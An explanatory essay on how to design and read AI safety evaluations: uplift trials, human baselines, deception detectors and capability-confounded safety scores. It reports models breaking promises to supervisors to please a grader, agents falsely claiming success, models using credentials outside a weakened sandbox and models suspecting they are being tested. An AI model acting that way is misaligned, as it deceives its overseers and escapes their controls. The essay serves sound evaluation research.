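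Language models helped much more with problems that people could solve on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to over 17% with language models. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Assignment to the two conditions was only partly random, since ten of the 57 participants alternated between them.

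The resources a control group has can determine the result. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper that describes the key method. The AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, perhaps because finding that paper would have been the hard part. The task also had faulty instructions, so this result is only weak evidence. But a study that gives its control group the key paper doesn't measure how much a model helps people find it.

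Some safety tests have no control group and only ask experts whether a model's output is dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used both a control group and expert graders. In this Amazon study, 527 non-experts planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been made with the model.

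The experts judged the model's instruction to be at least expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. All four shares were above the study's 10% threshold, so a test of output quality alone would have flagged all four areas. However, only the radiological plans met the study's definition of uplift over the internet.

That definition was strict, however, because the gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to improve an existing plan. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of their existing plans, but this didn't count. Such a rule prevents false alarms but misses some real dangers, which is a questionable trade-off in a safety test. In response to the radiological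 result, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, and the model passed a retest.

### What counts as human performance?

A human baseline can be as weak as any other. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

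To see how much such details matter, the researchers tested people on 960 two-choice questions from ten of these benchmarks. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question got 66.9% right. People who saw the question first and then studied the image at their own pace got 81.0%. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the first group, but only six beat the second.

Even the unhurried score can understate human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%, but the people in this study got no more than 61%, possibly because they couldn't zoom in. Using 61% as the human baseline would make many models look superhuman at a task that people can do almost perfectly.

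The study of biology novices has a similar weakness. Novices with language models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but some of their lead may have come from working longer. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that many human baselines are too poorly designed or described to support claims of superhuman performance. They published a checklist for researchers and used it to review 115 existing baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers many of the same points. Developers who follow it state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the model's. Those without a human baseline must explain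 why. Practice has fallen short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with it and found noticeable differences.

Even when the human baseline is good, matching it doesn't show that a model has the experts' skill. A text-only model beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays, so a claim that a model matches experts also needs a comparison with a trivial or simple baseline.

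### The same scenario without the temptation

An agent that deletes a log file may be hiding something, or it may be careless. Suppose it deletes the file in 12% of runs when the log records its mistake, and in 9% of runs when the log contains nothing worth hiding. The 9% is the rate of careless deletion, so only the other three percentage points could come from trying to hide the mistake. With 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

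Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, went further and compared opposite temptations to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of doing what its developers want. In most situations, the behavior that scores well is also what the developers want, so nobody can tell the two motives apart by watching the model.

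The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other set swapped what the grader and the leaders favored. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, neither of which had received safety training.

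| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% would mean little by itself, because the late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents. It might have misunderstood the promise or assumed everyone wanted it to finish the task. The 9% makes those explanations unlikely. Carelessness should affect both copies about equally, so it could explain only about 9 of the 87 percentage points.

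The researchers needed more than one attempt to find a fair comparison. At first they changed the model's belief about one party at a time, but the model tended to assume that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law required a certain coding style and adopted it, reasoning that the leaders must support the law. The researchers removed this ambiguity by setting two parties against each other. On a set of short programming tasks, the new method identified the right party for each of three models they had trained to please a known party.

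Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies with each other cancels much of this side effect, but comparing either one with the original model would not. The method also measures motives only in the kind of situation tested, which here was mostly coding.

Error and dishonesty are also easy to confuse when an agent reports on its own work. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for agents that claimed success after failing. Before calling a claim false, they reran the benchmark's scoring program, because the original score might have been wrong. All five agents they tested made false claims. But they note that their check can show only that a claim was false, not that the agent knew it.

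### Detecting rare deception

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a model's answers is deceptive. In 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest. Here is how three detectors would do:

| Detector | Accuracy | Deceptive answers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 99.90% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Right about 99% of deceptive and 99% of honest answers | 99.00% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
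| Stricter: catches 80%, with false alarms on 0.1% of honest answers | 99.88% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it is for rare diseases, because a detector that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy. Ten out of every eleven alarms from the detector with 99% accuracy are false. The third detector is probably the most useful, because a team could review its 180 alarms. Instead of relying on accuracy, developers should choose a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle, then report how much deception the detector catches at that rate.

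The AUC doesn't solve the problem either, because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that are far too high to use. The false-alarm rate also has to come from ordinary use of the model, since honest answers written for a test may be easier to recognise than the fiction, role play and honest mistakes in real conversations.

A detector that uses a model's internal activations should also be compared with a classifier that uses only the text. Researchers often produce deceptive examples by telling a model to lie, and those examples may differ from the honest ones in topic or wording. A detector could then succeed by picking up those differences. On AxBench, word counts alone did almost as well as the best detectors.

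Reading the text doesn't always work well. Sediqin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Advani and colleagues, who used language models to spot agents that falsely claimed success. No version had an AUC above 0.65, and the judges tended to be swayed by confident language. A detector of any kind with an AUC of 0.75 would be a real advance on that test, but a detector that reads activations and scores 0.96 would add little where a text classifier already scores 0.95. When an agent claims to have finished its work, a developer can often rerun the tests instead of using a detector.

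### Safer, or just more capable?

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability. If a "truthfulness" benchmark consists of hard factual questions, a model that knows more will score higher without being any more honest.

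Developers can allow for this by estimating the safety gain that capability alone would predict. Suppose that among earlier models, every two extra points of general capability came with one extra point on a safety benchmark. A new model scores ten points higher on capability and six points higher on safety than the last one. The capability gain predicts five of those six points, and a new safety method might have contributed the remaining one.

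Much of what public benchmarks measure may be open to this problem. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 62% concerned a tendency to make things up and 31% concerned reliability, and models could improve on both as they become more capable. None of it concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. Fewer mistakes make a model safer for some uses, but a more capable model can also give more help to somebody planning an attack.

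The other comparison is with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The rating alone would not have shown that increase. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, and more often agreed to say things it knew to be false.

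Anthropic's tests of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, show how much one can conclude from such a comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), the company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment they were supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

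The fall from 39% is too large to be due to chance, so Mythos 5.2 behaved better than Mythos 5 on this test, but the figures don't show that it behaved better than Opus 5.5. Anthropic would need more than 100,000 scenarios for each model to detect a difference of 0.2 points reliably.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5.2 would also behave better outside a test. Compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute separately tested a pre-release version and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

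Suppose the same 96% applied in Anthropic's sandbox, and the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious. All the misbehaviour would then have come from the other 4% of scenarios, and an overall rate of 3.1% would mean the model misbehaved in 78% of them. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is consistent with the overall rate. Anthropic could narrow the range of possibilities by reporting separate rates for runs with and without signs of suspicion. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may recognise a test.

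### Weak comparisons and weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for example with better prompts, more tools or more attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which hides danger in a safety test. A weak baseline has the opposite effect and makes the model look more capable. Companies have a reason to elicit well when they want to advertise a high score, but not to try very hard when they want to show that a model is harmless.

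Uplift is the gap between the AI group and the internet group. A tester can shrink it by giving the internet group unusual help or by training the AI group poorly in using the model. Strengthening the baseline can therefore hide a risk, although it is the cautious choice when researchers claim that a new forecasting method is better. The internet group should have what a real attacker would have, and the AI group should know how to get the most out of the model.

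In the screen-based study, novices using language models scored 0.253 on a test of molecular biology, while experts scored 0.325 and the language models working alone scored 0.492. Somebody who handed in a model's answers would have beaten the experts' average, but readers of a report that left out the models' own scores would have concluded that AI didn't bring people up to expert level on this test. Zhang and colleagues also scored refusals as 0 on one benchmark. That is a fair way to test a model with its safeguards working, but it understates what the model could do for someone who got past them. About 90% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty in doing so.

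In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although heavier users did no better at growing cells. A reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found a more important limit. In the original analysis of one task, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. That suggested the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill.

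For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the laboratory notebooks. In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 novices had used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method, so they would have failed however skilled they were. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial was a fair test of mid-2025 models, but it's a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

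No single test can show how dangerous a model might become with more skilled users. Testers can at least report separate scores for the model alone, ordinary users with the model, and skilled users with the model. The differences can be large. For example, written guidance nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's average gain on scientific benchmarks.

### The objection that this takes too long

Strict comparisons can slow down urgent work. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A safety finding that comes after two more models have been released may be no use to the people who had to decide whether to release the first one.

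METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a reply by one of the researchers who ran the trial. The researcher proposes holding large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether faster tests still give the right answer. Companies would keep running the faster tests on every model. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there, and the total cost is similar to that of building some biology benchmarks.

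METR's proposal works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company can't take back published weights, so it has to do the slow comparison before publishing them. It also has to do the comparison before any release where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

Most of the other comparisons are quick. Running an agent that does nothing takes minutes, and rerunning a scenario without the temptation, scoring last year's model or training a text classifier takes hours or days. Companies also don't need to wait for a missing comparison before adding a safeguard. They can restrict a model because a preliminary test looks worrying, as long as they don't describe that test as proof. METR recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

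Some researchers doubt that large trials are the right goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, concludes that uplift studies should describe how people work with AI instead of testing a hypothesis. Description is useful, since the notebooks showed why so many novices had failed. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether people with AI did better than people without it, and description can't show that.

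### A list of requirements

Two further problems affect every kind of claim. The first is that results change from run to run. Sediqin and colleagues had five agents repeat 108 professional tasks five times. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks shifted between pass, partial success and failure. They also checked 84 recorded passes for four things: whether the scoring program gave the same result again, the agent had done the work, it had reported honestly, and the result was stable. Only 19 met all four conditions, although some fell short only because nobody could rerun the scoring program.

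The second problem is unreliable graders. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so 26 of 55 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Before anybody relies on an evaluation to make a decision about safety, it should meet these requirements:

- The testers chose the comparison, and the result that would count as a pass, before they ran the test.
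- For uplift, they randomly assigned people to use the model or only the internet, and recruited enough of them to detect a difference that would matter.
- For a claim to match experts, people and models did the same task, and the report states who the people were, how long they had and what they could use.
- For misbehaviour, the report gives the rate with the temptation and the rate without it.
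- For a detector, it gives the share of deception caught at a fixed false-alarm rate in ordinary use, next to the result for a text-only classifier.
- For a claim of greater safety, it gives the scores of earlier models, the change in general capability, and how often each model suspected a test.
- For a claim that a model can't do something, it describes how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.
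- For every claim, it gives the spread over repeated runs and the evidence that the graders are reliable.
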